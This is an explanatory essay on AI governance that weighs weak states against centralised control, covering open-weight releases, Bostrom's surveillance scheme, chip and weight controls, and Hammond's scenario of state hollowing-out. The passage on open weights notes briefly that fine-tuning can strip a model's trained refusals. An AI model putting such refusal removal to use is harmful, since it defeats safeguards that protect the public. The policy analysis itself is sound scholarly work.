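# Weak states and centralised authority as dangers in AI governance

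## The two dangers, and what open weights change

The governance of artificial intelligence (AI) covers the laws, institutions and company rules that determine who may build and use AI systems, and on what terms. Some writers expect that once anyone can have powerful AI, it will arm criminals and extremists whom weak governments cannot police, and that the disorder will provoke a harsh reaction. Others are more afraid that the controls proposed to prevent this could give a government or a company power that nobody could check. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) raises both concerns, stating that some models might enable acute misuse if their developers released them for download, and that others might concentrate large amounts of power if their developers kept them closed.

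The nine cases below include influential arguments from both sides, along with studies, incidents, government actions and laws that readers can use to test those arguments. The cases are not a random sample, so they can show that something is possible or has happened, but not how often to expect it.

### State capacity

State capacity is a government's ability to do what it decides to do, such as collect taxes, enforce the law and protect people. A weak state lacks the capacity to protect its people or enforce its rules. In *The Narrow Corridor*, a history of the struggle between states and societies, Acemoglu and Robinson (2019) trace capacity above all to officials who are present across the state's territory and have the means and motive to do their work.

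The American government has counted its population every ten years since 1790. The count shows where people live, which the government needs to know to tax them, serve them and share out seats in Congress. Lebanon, by contrast, has held no census since 1932. A 1943 pact divided the country's political offices among its religious communities based on that count, and no community trusts the others enough to want a new census. The communities now do much of what a state normally does, including using force, since the Shia group Hezbollah keeps its own army. When the main landfill closed in July 2015, the government had no other site ready and rubbish piled up in Beirut. Lebanon has plenty of educated people who know how a capable state works, but on Acemoglu and Robinson's account its state is weak because each community fears that a rival would capture a strong one.

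Scholars usually measure a state's capacity by how much tax it collects. Government revenue is close to 50% of national income in western and northern Europe and below 10% in many sub-Saharan African countries, according to *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2022). Tax revenue is at best a rough guide to a state's capacity to govern AI, since a government that taxes well may still employ few people who can investigate a computer intrusion.

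### The narrow corridor

The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people would live in constant fear of one another until they submitted to a single overwhelming power. He called this power the Leviathan, after a biblical sea monster, and thought any Leviathan would do, however it came to rule. Acemoglu and Robinson agree that a state is necessary but reject the rest of his argument, and they distinguish three kinds of Leviathan.

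An absent Leviathan is a state too weak to keep order. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, people joke that each of the country's six constitutions has had the same Article 15, which reads "fend for yourself". A weak state does not always lead to violence, because custom can keep the peace instead. But custom tends to do this by binding people closely to chiefs, elders and husbands.

"Despotic Leviathan" is Acemoglu and Robinson's term for a strong state that society cannot restrain. In the autumn of 1959, the farmers of Huaidian, a Chinese commune, brought in an ordinary harvest of 5.955 million kilograms of grain. The Communist Party had decided to collect 6 million, so it took everything. By the following June, a third of the population, 12,134 people, had died, most of them from hunger. Only a capable state could have done this, and Acemoglu and Robinson attribute the killing to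 ordinary people having no say in how the state used its capacity.

A shackled Leviathan is a strong state in a society strong enough to hold it to account. The book's example is Wyoming, where in 1892 a trainload of gunmen set out with a list of seventy men to kill. Local lawmen besieged them and federal cavalry arrested them. The same government also answers to voters, who often remove its leaders, and to citizens who protest when it oversteps.

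Liberty, which Acemoglu and Robinson define as freedom from domination by anyone, therefore needs both a state strong enough to stop people from dominating their less well-armed neighbours and a society organised enough to stop the state from dominating everyone. A written constitution cannot restrain the state unless somebody is able to enforce it against the government. Robinson told Prospect, a British magazine, that the basic problem is how to create a centralised authority and then how to control it.

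The "narrow corridor" is a region on a graph that plots the power of the state (vertical axis) against the power of society (horizontal axis). Despotic states lie above the corridor and absent states below it. Inside it, state and society each grow stronger by contending with the other. For example, the founders of the United States wanted a much stronger federal government, but several state conventions refused to ratify the constitution without explicit protection for individual rights, and the country got both a stronger government and the Bill of Rights. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that such contests eventually produce more state capacity than despotism does, because people hide from a state they cannot control instead of reporting honestly to it.

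Acemoglu and Robinson's 2022 article turns the story into a formal model. Elites invest in state capacity, society invests in its ability to organise, and the two compete to set policy. Capacity becomes easier to build once a side has passed a certain threshold, so a small early lead can grow into lasting dominance. As a result, the same push towards a stronger state can bring a weak state into balance with society or turn a balanced one despotic. New powers to police AI would be such a push, so on this theory nobody can say whether they are dangerous without knowing where the country started.

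The theory allows for a larger state, but holds that society's power should grow along with it. Acemoglu and Robinson argue this in *The Narrow Corridor to Liberty*, a talk at the World Bank, in answer to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who feared that the welfare state would end in servitude. They think society's power did grow with the state's in Sweden from the 1930s. Mistakes are hard to undo, however. Acemoglu argues in MIT News' *The permanent struggle for liberty* that a despotic state reinforces itself the longer it lasts.

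The scheme has limits that matter when someone applies it to AI, as Samuel Hammond does in "AI and Leviathan". It reduces politics to two variables, which Acemoglu and Robinson call a huge simplification. They define the power of society as people's ability to act together. A lone attacker with a capable model adds nothing to that ability, so spreading AI widely does not necessarily strengthen society in that sense. Some countries also have both a weak state and a weak society. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026), which places countries on the graph using scores from a language model, puts Congo near the bottom on both. The scores are thin evidence, because the model had probably learned the book's verdicts in training, but they fit Acemoglu and Robinson's point that there is no corridor to enter in the graph's bottom-left corner.

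### Weights, and why nobody can recall them

An AI model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that it uses to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, has 2.8 trillion of them. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and runs the model as a service, so it can monitor users' requests, refuse some of them and cut a user off. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them privately and alter them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* estimates that the best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by only several months.

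People often call such models "open source", but full open source also requires the developer to publish the code and the training data, or at least a thorough account of the data, so that outsiders can check how the model came to behave as it does. James Landay, a director of Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, calls the release of weights alone "open distribution" in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026). The distinction matters politically because an open-weight release spreads the use of AI much further than the ability to make it. People who download the weights can use and modify the model, but they cannot rebuild it and still depend on the developer for the next one.

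A developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. A developer that regrets a release can take down its own copy and ask the sites that host the file to do the same, which stops some new downloads. But it cannot delete the copies already on other people's machines, and their owners can pass them on directly. Licence terms do little to help, since the people most likely to cause harm are the least likely to obey them. In March 2023 Meta tried to restrict who could have its LLaMA model, and Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, cite that release as proof that such restrictions are hard to enforce.

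The developer also loses control over the model's safety. The provider of a closed service can correct a flaw for every user at once, but a fix to an open-weight model reaches only those who install it. Users can remove a model's trained refusals by fine-tuning it (training it further on their own examples), and Tse and colleagues note that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken the refusals. Their claim deserves some weight because Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open models, helped produce the framework.

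Some control over a model remains after its weights are released. The largest models need costly hardware and skilled staff, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced groups, though that barrier will fall as computing gets cheaper. Many users rent machines instead of owning them, and Kapoor and colleagues point out that specialised hosting companies know which models they are running and could help to monitor them. Governments that want to police a released model therefore have to deal with hosts and users, which takes far more state capacity than instructing one developer.

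### Marginal risk and the offence–defence balance

How dangerous a release is depends on its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what would exist without it. If an open-weight model gives a would-be poisoner only what a web search already gives, its marginal risk is close to zero, however alarming the answer looks. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) described a high-level consensus that marginal risk was the right test for openness.

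Agreeing to judge open models by their marginal risk has not settled how much risk they add. Kapoor and colleagues surveyed seven kinds of misuse, including scams, cyberattacks and bioweapons, and found that past studies had mostly failed to measure marginal risk. They were writing in February 2024 about models such as Llama 2, so their finding shows how poor the evidence was then and doesn't show that today's far more capable models are safe. The choice of baseline is also open to dispute. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of releases could each add little risk but together add a great deal. Using closed models as the baseline can also mislead, because a closed service may offer the same capability but monitor for abuse.

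The offence–defence balance is a separate question of whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more once both have it. A model that finds flaws in software favours defence if the software's owners repair the flaws before attackers exploit them, and offence if they do not. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes open models in these terms, since openness lets more people find and fix weaknesses but also lets more people exploit them. The balance can differ between countries that have the same model. A flaw-finding tool may help a government with a competent security service and leave a government without such a service worse off.

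### Two questions that people merge

AI capability can be widely spread or concentrated, and in either case the authority over it may or may not be strong and accountable. Arguments about open weights often conflate the two issues by treating "decentralised" and "controlled" as opposite ends of one scale.

| | Authority is strong and accountable | Authority is weak, or strong but unaccountable |
|---|---|---|
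| **Capable AI is widely spread** | Anyone can download capable models; police and courts pursue those who misuse them, under laws that voters can change | Gangs use models that the police cannot counter, or a despotic government turns the same models on its own people |
| **Capable AI is in few hands** | A few developers run closed models under rules that courts and a legislature enforce | One ruler or company holds the best models, and no court or legislature can restrain it |

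The two failures in the right-hand column need opposite remedies. A weak state needs more capacity, but more capacity would make a despotic state worse, and what that state needs is restraint.

The top row has a parallel in ancient Greece, where bronze weapons were so expensive that only the elite had them, until cheap iron let ordinary citizens arm themselves. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that this shifted power away from the Athenian elite, and reformers such as Solon and Cleisthenes then built institutions that secured the gain. Weapons are also widely spread in Lebanon, among Hezbollah and the armed clans of the Bekaa Valley, but the state controls none of them. The parallel with AI is loose, because an Athenian with a spear was formidable only alongside other Athenians, while much of the worry about AI concerns what one person could do alone.

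A company can hold centralised authority, which here means control over AI or through AI by one government, agency, company or small group. Kapoor and colleagues observe that the developer of a closed model decides unilaterally what the model may do for everyone who uses it. Stanford HAI raises the same concern about a handful of firms that set the price of access and choose who gets it. Customers can leave such a firm if it has good rivals, but they cannot vote it out, and the main outside check on it is a government able to enforce its own laws. A weak state cannot police the people who misuse a downloaded model, and it has little power over the foreign company that controls a closed one.

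## Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis and the case for stronger policing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known case for stronger policing of dangerous technology in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided black balls through luck rather than care.

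In his main example, Bostrom imagines that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could not have kept the easy method secret for long, because other physicists would have found it too, and no government could have collected all the world's glass, metal and batteries. In the version that Bostrom calls optimistic, bombers destroy many cities, and the survivors live without glass or electricity under constant surveillance and may be executed on the spot for owning banned materials. In the pessimistic version, law and order collapse and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons. In Acemoglu and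 Robinson's terms, the first outcome is a despotic Leviathan and the second an absent one.

### The hypothesis

Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (1.2 billion people today) or a fall in world GDP of more than half lasting over a decade.

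The default condition has three features:

1. States have limited means of preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even where over 99% of the population strongly opposes the act.
2. The world has limited means of global governance. It has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, above all when vital security interests are at stake.
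3. People and states have diverse motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Every existing state is weak by this standard, because even a well-run country fails to prevent some murders. A country can tolerate that failure as long as one murderer can kill only a few people.

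### Who could do the damage

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities into four types, according to who causes the harm and why.

In Type 1, which he calls "easy nukes", it is moderately easy for individuals or small groups to cause great harm, or extremely easy for them to cause moderate harm. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could instead use that year to make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years. Groups such as al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, have tried to get both nuclear and biological weapons.

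In Type 2a, "safe first strike", the danger comes from states and other powerful actors. During the Cold War, missile submarines were so hard to find that each superpower could expect retaliation if it attacked. If submarines had been easy to track, each side would have had a strong reason to strike first. Bostrom notes that a race to build superintelligent AI could have the same structure, if the leading developer had to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless. In a footnote he adds the case of rulers who kill much of their own population to keep power. Revolt and economic collapse usually make this self-defeating, but an AI police force and robot workers could remove both restraints. He also expects that these technologies would often remove the ruler's motive, since a ruler who had them would already be secure and rich.

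In Type 2b, "worse global warming", the harm comes from a great many people who each do a little damage for ordinary reasons such as money. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive that the same emissions would bring 15 or 20 degrees of warming instead of three. To prevent this, states would have to agree on limits and enforce them.

In Type 0, "surprising strangelets", nobody intends harm. A physics experiment might, for instance, start a process that converts the planet into a strange form of matter. Experts have misjudged experiments before. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15.

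Preventive policing is central only to addressing Type 1 vulnerabilities. It may do harm in Type 2a cases because, as Bostrom points out, the bloodiest wars between states have depended on those states' ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. Arguments about who may download a model mostly concern Type 1, while a race between governments or companies to build the strongest model is a Type 2a problem that better domestic policing would not solve.

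### How a few people add up to a large risk

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. Their motives may be hatred, revenge, delusion, extortion or curiosity. Punishment cannot deter such people, so they have to be stopped before they act.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1 person in 10 million would use a tool of mass destruction, a tenth of Bostrom's rate. In a world of 8 billion, that is 800 people. If all of them can get the tool and each has a 0.1% chance of escaping prevention, the chance that all 800 fail is 0.999^800, or about 45%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 55%, even though the authorities can expect to stop 999 of every 1,000 attempts.

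If N people have the motive and the tool, and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The table shows how this chance varies.

| Willing people who can get the tool | 1% escape prevention | 0.1% escape | 0.01% escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| **800 (all of them)** | over 99.9% | 55% | 7.7% |
| **80 (one in ten)** | 55% | 7.7% | 0.8% |
| **8 (one in a hundred)** | 7.7% | 0.8% | 0.08% |

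Cutting access tenfold lowers the risk about as much as making the police ten times less likely to miss an attempt. To bring the risk from all 800 people down to 1%, police alone could miss no more than about one attempt in 80,000. At Bostrom's rate of one in a million, there would be 8,000 such people, and if each had a 0.1% chance of escaping the police, at least one success would be almost certain.

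The table also assumes that policing is equally good everywhere. If 5% of the 800 instead live in weak states, where each has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of those 40 succeeds is over 98%, however good the police are elsewhere. Bostrom likewise writes that if a single malicious use of some biotechnology could kill billions, it would be unacceptable for even one state to lack the means to watch and control its citizens. He compares a state that refused to adopt such measures on grounds of privacy or personal freedom to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. A country inside the narrow corridor would then count as dangerously weak because its society restrains its government.

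The example assumes that a single success is a catastrophe, which fits a self-spreading pathogen but not a bomb that destroys one city. It also assumes that the tool's power is known. Halving the number of willing people in the example cuts the risk from 55% to 33%. Bostrom suggests that halving the residual would more plausibly cut Type 1 risk by 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether a black ball would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive. Over most of that range, the world has either far more willing people than a catastrophe requires or far fewer.

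In this formula, a new AI model's marginal risk is how much it raises the number of people with access or their chance of success. The formula does not specify how large that increase is for any real model.

### The surveillance scheme and what Bostrom claims for it

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very effective prevention might look like. The name comes from a prison design in which a guard can see every inmate. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that upload continuously. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to an officer at a monitoring station, who can question the wearer or send police or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own. The software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and human overseers watch the officers for abuse.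 Bostrom deliberately chose Orwellian names as a reminder of how governments could use such a system.

Bostrom calculates that if the price fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1% of world GDP. For 8 billion people, the total would be $1.12 trillion a year. The $140 is an assumed future price, not an estimate based on the cost of equipment and staff. He adds that at this price the system would plausibly save money overall by preventing ordinary crime.

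Bostrom argues that governments may not be able to wait for a black ball to appear before building such a system, because the system would take many years to build and the warning might last only days or hours, for example if a blogger explained how anyone could turn a newly published laboratory result into a weapon. Governments could build the system early and leave it mostly unused, but he concedes that this creates a "turnkey totalitarianism" that a later government could switch on. As a partial safeguard, he suggests requiring several independent parties to consent before the system can operate, though he leaves open how likely this is to work in practice.

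Bostrom claims only that his analysis gives a "pro tanto" reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. Readers often take this as a recommendation. The strength of the reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He regards its truth as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He discusses the drawbacks of these measures only briefly, because he considers them well known, and does not judge whether the measures are justified overall.

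Bostrom also describes milder steps, such as background checks for some laboratory staff, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that people do not buy their own synthesis machines. Choosing between these companies and privately owned machines is much like choosing between closed and open-weight AI models. Bostrom thinks the milder steps would help against particular black balls, but that only the larger changes might protect against black balls in general.

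### Is the danger real, and is surveillance the answer?

In a 2018 blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson responded to an early version of the paper and objected to Bostrom's decision to say little about the drawbacks of stronger government. Hanson argues that if scholars search for unfamiliar benefits of stronger government, they should search equally hard for unfamiliar harms. He also worries that extreme cases make bad law, since people can invent unlikely disasters on both sides and have no good way to weigh them against each other.

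Hanson also doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive. Nobody had shown him a data series with such a trend for guns, germs or hacking. He quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that weapons had become enormously more lethal up to the hydrogen bomb, but that nuclear weapons were about as lethal per dollar as an AK-47 and needed large support teams. This is a good answer to anyone who says the trend is already visible, but a weaker one to Bostrom, because a discovery like easy nukes would arrive without any trend beforehand. Hanson was also writing before today's AI models existed. He does not conclude that governments should stay weak, and suggests that the best lesson may be to improve governance so that society can have its benefits without suffering from its failures.

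Some defenders of rapid scientific progress accept that black balls may exist but deny that surveillance is the only protection. Vaccines and better masks could limit the harm from an engineered pathogen, and faster research would shorten the time between a new danger and its remedy. But vaccinating everyone takes much longer than inventing a vaccine, and an attacker needs to succeed only once. Bostrom could also reply that if masks were enough, the pathogen would not be a black ball. That reply would mean, however, that nobody can use the hypothesis to justify policing a particular technology without first showing that ordinary defences would fail.

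The same critics argue more convincingly that a government able to prevent a disaster may choose not to. Many governments could end wasteful farm subsidies, for example, but keep them because a small, organised group benefits. A world government with the powers Bostrom describes might also serve such groups, and might seek out black balls to use against rebels.

*Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, by the astronomer Milan Ćirković, offers two additions to Bostrom's framework without trying to refute it. Ćirković thinks the urn is a poor model because it makes invention look random. A good mechanic knows how a car's parts depend on one another and which are likely to fail, and Ćirković believes researchers could map technologies in a similar way. They could then find the black balls in advance and leave them alone. Existing forecasting methods fall far short of such a map.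 A detailed one could also help attackers, a problem Bostrom raises about risk assessment generally.

Ćirković's second addition is that the apocalyptic residual is not a fixed group. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the people who would destroy civilisation, so heavy surveillance could produce more of the people it is meant to catch. The example is Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. In the worked example, if the police became ten times better but made ten times as many people willing to attack, the risk would stay at 55%. Ćirković supports the idea with the novel and scholarship on totalitarian ideology but gives no count of actual attackers, and Aum Shinrikyo arose in democratic Japan. Even so, the size of the residual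 is one of the least certain numbers in Bostrom's argument, and it can't be assumed to stay the same when policing changes.

### Caplan on why tyrannies have ended

The economist Bryan Caplan writes in *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter in a book that Bostrom and Ćirković edited, that totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. However, the main regimes did not last long. Hitler's fell within thirteen years, and the Soviet Union and China became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. In *What the Future Holds*, his 2005 Econlib summary of the chapter, Caplan asks whether totalitarianism is short-lived by nature or the world was lucky.

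Caplan argues that a totalitarian regime lasts only if each new leader still believes in it. As long as freer countries exist, the regime must either let its future leaders learn from them, which weakens their belief, or fall behind. He therefore sees great danger in any technology that solves this succession problem, and in any move towards world government. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, lists the technologies that worry him: better surveillance, methods of engineering people's behaviour, and longer lives for dictators.

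Bostrom's two remedies, surveillance and global governance, are close to the conditions that Caplan thinks would make tyranny permanent. Bostrom grants much of this and warns that political progress might end for good if a harmful ideology captured a world government. The two arguments conflict most sharply over enforcement abroad. If only one country watched its citizens closely, they could still compare it with freer neighbours, which on Caplan's account limits how long its despotism could last. But Bostrom's worst cases require every country to police its people, which would leave no freer neighbours for comparison.

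Caplan describes how a tyranny could last but does not show that one is likely. After reading the whole book in 2008, he wrote on Econlib that nuclear war was the only threat in it that gave him pause.

### Nonproliferation applied to AI

Bostrom's imagined scheme relies on watching people. Governments have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons largely by watching materials instead, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes doing the same for AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies training data, at the time. They want to keep dangerous AI from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states.

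Aum Shinrikyo, a cult with limited expertise, released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring over 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues take the attack as a warning. They fear that AI guidance would let a similar group do far more harm, and report that some leading models without safeguards already outperform experts on numerous virology benchmarks. These benchmarks test knowledge, which is only part of what an attacker needs to make and spread a pathogen.

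They would base release on the offence–defence balance, letting a technology spread freely if it favours defence, restricting it if it favours attackers and could cause catastrophic harm, and treating the cases in between as open to debate. They place bioweapons in the restricted group because a cure takes longer to develop than a pathogen takes to spread. They also include attacks on power and water systems, whose operators may leave known flaws unrepaired for years, but consider frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, much easier to defend.

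The restrictions would cover chips, weights and finished models:

- **Chips.** Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence that names the buyer and any planned transfer, and inspectors would check that the chips stayed where the records said. Chips could also estimate their own location from signal delays, accurately enough to tell which country they are in, and stop working if someone moved them or if a periodic permission lapsed. The aim is to reduce smuggling, not to end it.
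- **Weights.** Developers would guard their weights against terrorists and against employees who believe that everyone should have them. Hendrycks and colleagues do not ask for protection against the most capable states, which could take years and drive out foreign researchers. They think that publishing the weights of a model able to help make weapons of mass destruction may be far more dangerous than losing them to a rival superpower. They therefore suggest an international ban on releasing models that match expert virologists.
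- **Models.** Developers would train their models to refuse dangerous requests, filter what goes in and out, and give verified scientists wider access. Governments would test these safeguards. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest legal liability as an alternative to licensing developers, because good practice changes every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up.

Low state capacity is part of the reason for preferring liability, but liability still requires a capable state. A court would have to trace an attack to a model and make the developer pay, and the damage from a successful bioweapon could exceed any company's assets.

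Publishing a model's weights defeats two of the three layers, since users can then run the model privately and train away its refusals, and leaves only the control of chips. To show that chips matter, Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to train models and their scores on standard tests. This is good evidence that more computing power makes better models, but it does not show that any particular dangerous ability will keep requiring a lot of it. Chip controls will protect less as developers learn to get the same ability from fewer chips.

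In the worked example, these measures mainly limit access. They require much less surveillance of ordinary people than Bostrom's scheme does. They could also protect a weak state that cannot police AI itself, as long as the countries that make and sell the chips cooperate. But whoever renews a chip's permission can also refuse for reasons unrelated to terrorism, and a country that imports all its chips could do little about it.

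Hendrycks and colleagues reject a "hands-off" strategy, whose supporters fear that chip controls would concentrate power and enable a world government. Others object that nonproliferation makes societies brittle, while Hammond argues that openness could produce despotism. Hendrycks and colleagues also reject the opposite extreme, a government project to monopolise superintelligence, mainly because rivals would sabotage it. They expect the threat of sabotage to deter any state from seeking a monopoly, much as the threat of retaliation deterred nuclear attack. Even if that threat stopped one government from dominating the others, a government could still use AI to dominate its own citizens.

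## Hammond's "AI and Leviathan": how weak states and open release could end in despotism

Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. Samuel Hammond, chief economist of the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, worries just as much about how governments will react if that fails. Hammond used to be a hardcore libertarian and still supports rapid technological progress. His *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of three essays published by the foundation, argues that people who give everyone powerful AI for the sake of freedom may end up less free.

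### The argument in seven steps

Hammond spreads the argument over all three essays. Put in order, it runs as follows:

1. AI makes it cheap to find things out and to act on them. Once capable models are public, almost anyone can use them for good or harm.
2. Nobody gains by abstaining alone, so almost everyone adopts AI.
3. Few people will use it to do serious harm, but everyone has to guard against those few.
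4. Governments adopt AI more slowly than the people and companies they govern, so they lose some of their ability to keep order.
5. People still want order, and somebody will supply it. That may be private companies, or a government that thinks its authority is at stake.
6. AI also makes it much cheaper to watch people, so a government that wants to restore order through surveillance will have the means.
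7. Releasing dangerous capabilities faster than people can build defences could therefore bring on despotism.

The first two steps of Hammond's argument come from a thought experiment. Suppose everyone could suddenly buy cheap glasses that look ordinary but see through walls and clothing, even in old photographs. A wearer might notice a lump on a friend's thyroid in time to save the friend's life, but nobody would have any privacy at home. Hammond thinks society could respond in three ways. The culture could change so that people stopped minding nudity. People could adapt by wearing lead underwear and building thicker walls. Or the government could ban the glasses and create an "x-ray Leviathan" to inspect people's eyewear and punish offenders.

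A voluntary agreement not to use the glasses would not last, because each person is better off with a pair whatever the others do, even if everyone would prefer a world without them. Hammond says the glasses are barely a metaphor, because researchers have already used AI to work out people's poses from how their bodies disturb Wi-Fi signals.

Only the third response requires a Leviathan. Hammond prefers the second, and suggests that speeding up defensive uses of AI may be the best way to make adaptation easier than a crackdown. His argument therefore depends on the offence–defence balance, especially on how soon the defences are ready.

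### The printing press and the attacks of 2001

Hammond uses the English Civil War, which began in 1642, to show that an information technology can help bring down a government. The printing press was about two centuries old by then, but the number of printed works had only recently begun to rise sharply. Cheap print made people aware of how differently their neighbours thought. It also helped Puritan separatists and other dissenters find one another and organise against the established church. Parliament was contesting the Crown's authority at the same time, and within a few years the country had fought a war and executed its king.

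In the long run, printing also made states stronger. Hammond argues that centralised governments that could tax and administer owed much to print, and that individual rights and the rule of law developed alongside them. He therefore expects AI to be disruptive first and perhaps liberating later.

His other main example is the terrorism of 2001. On 11 September, 19 men killed nearly 3,000 people. Letters containing anthrax then killed five more, and in December a passenger tried to light a bomb in his shoe during a flight. The United States responded in all three of the ways Hammond describes. It fortified its airports and borders, it passed the Patriot Act and paid for new surveillance, and its people got used to the inconvenience. Hammond thinks the country overreacted. He cites an estimate that fear of flying caused about 1,600 extra road deaths in the following year, because people drove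 instead. The security measures outlasted the fear, and the government has since used some of them against domestic threats.

Hammond explains the overreaction with what Nassim Taleb calls the minority rule, in which a small group that cannot or will not compromise sets the rule for everyone. Many shared spaces ban peanuts, for example, although fewer than 2% of Americans are allergic to them. Hammond expects a few dangerous users of AI to have a similar effect, so that more and more places operate like airports. Bostrom also starts from a small number of determined attackers, but he asks how many of them would get through, while Hammond focuses on the burden on everyone else.

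### Why states are the size they are

In his second essay, Hammond explains why AI might change how much governments do. His argument relies on transaction costs, the costs of finding someone to deal with, agreeing terms and checking that they keep their word. The economist Ronald Coase used these costs to explain why companies exist. A company hires its own staff when outside contractors would be harder to monitor and direct.

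Hammond applies the same reasoning to states. People who live near a polluting factory could in principle each negotiate with its owner, but it is much cheaper for a government to tax the pollution. Governments take on the jobs that are cheaper to do centrally, so when transaction costs change, those jobs change too.

The cost of monitoring is especially important. Hammond cites a study of the American federal bureaucracy from 1817 to 1905 by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso. Railways and telegraph lines reached different parts of the country at different times, so the economists could estimate how better communication affected government. They found that the bureaucracy grew partly because politicians could now monitor distant officials. Where monitoring was expensive, the state stayed small and relied on personal trust.

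AI could make monitoring far cheaper still, but Hammond does not claim to know whether bureaucracies would grow as a result. Regulators might write much more detailed rules, or they might need far fewer staff because software would check compliance.

Hammond expects the most intrusive monitoring in liberal countries to move into private hands. If AI produced a nearly perfect lie detector, American police could not simply use it on a suspect, because the constitution protects people from self-incrimination. Federal law also stops employers from demanding lie detector tests, but that law would be hard to enforce if an employer only needed a secret recording of a worker's face. Since private organisations also adopt AI faster than governments do, he expects liberal governments to become weaker relative to the rest of society.

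Hammond predicts that governments will come to see AI as a threat to their sovereignty and be "tempted to clamp down in a totalitarian fashion". His example is China, whose leaders invested more in internet surveillance after studying the Arab Spring, the uprisings of 2010 and 2011 that protesters organised partly online. In 2023 Chinese regulators drafted rules that would require chatbot providers to verify their users and pass security reviews.

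### What follows for open models

Hammond uses this conclusion to criticise "open source maximalism", the urge to release powerful models to everyone as soon as they are trained. He names George Hotz, a hacker and entrepreneur who wants to release even models with dangerous uses as quickly as possible. Hammond argues that if such models help attackers before others can adapt, releasing them could hasten the AI Leviathan that Hotz is trying to prevent.

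Hammond does not oppose open models in general. He expects them to be an essential check on a monopoly by the state or a few large companies as more of the economy comes to depend on closed models. He also says the essays are not a case for pausing AI development, even if a pause were possible. He wants new oversight of the most powerful models and sees a huge middle ground between immediate release and a licensing agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. He does not say how to decide which models are too dangerous to release.

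### A state that hollows out

The third essay describes what Hammond calls the "techno-feudalist" timeline, which he expects if the American government hardly adapts. In this scenario, the government withdraws to a few core tasks rather than becoming a despotic Leviathan, and private organisations take over much of its work, including security.

Hammond thinks private organisations would have several advantages over governments. They do not have to respect people's rights in the way a government does. Customers may trust them more because they have reputations to protect and contracts to keep. They can also exclude people, which makes a protected space easier to run. His small-scale example is ride-hailing apps. In about five years, taxis' share of such trips in New York fell from roughly 90% to about 10%, and power over the trade passed from a public commission to competing companies.

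The scenario unfolds over about two decades:

- **Early 2030s.** Regulators can no longer keep track of the economy. AI accountants make tax affairs so complicated that audits collapse. AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, so businesses take their disputes to private AI arbitrators.
- **Late 2030s.** Neighbourhoods buy drones and link hundreds of doorbell cameras, which alert residents when they recognise a known burglar's walk. The federal government relies on companies for most large projects.
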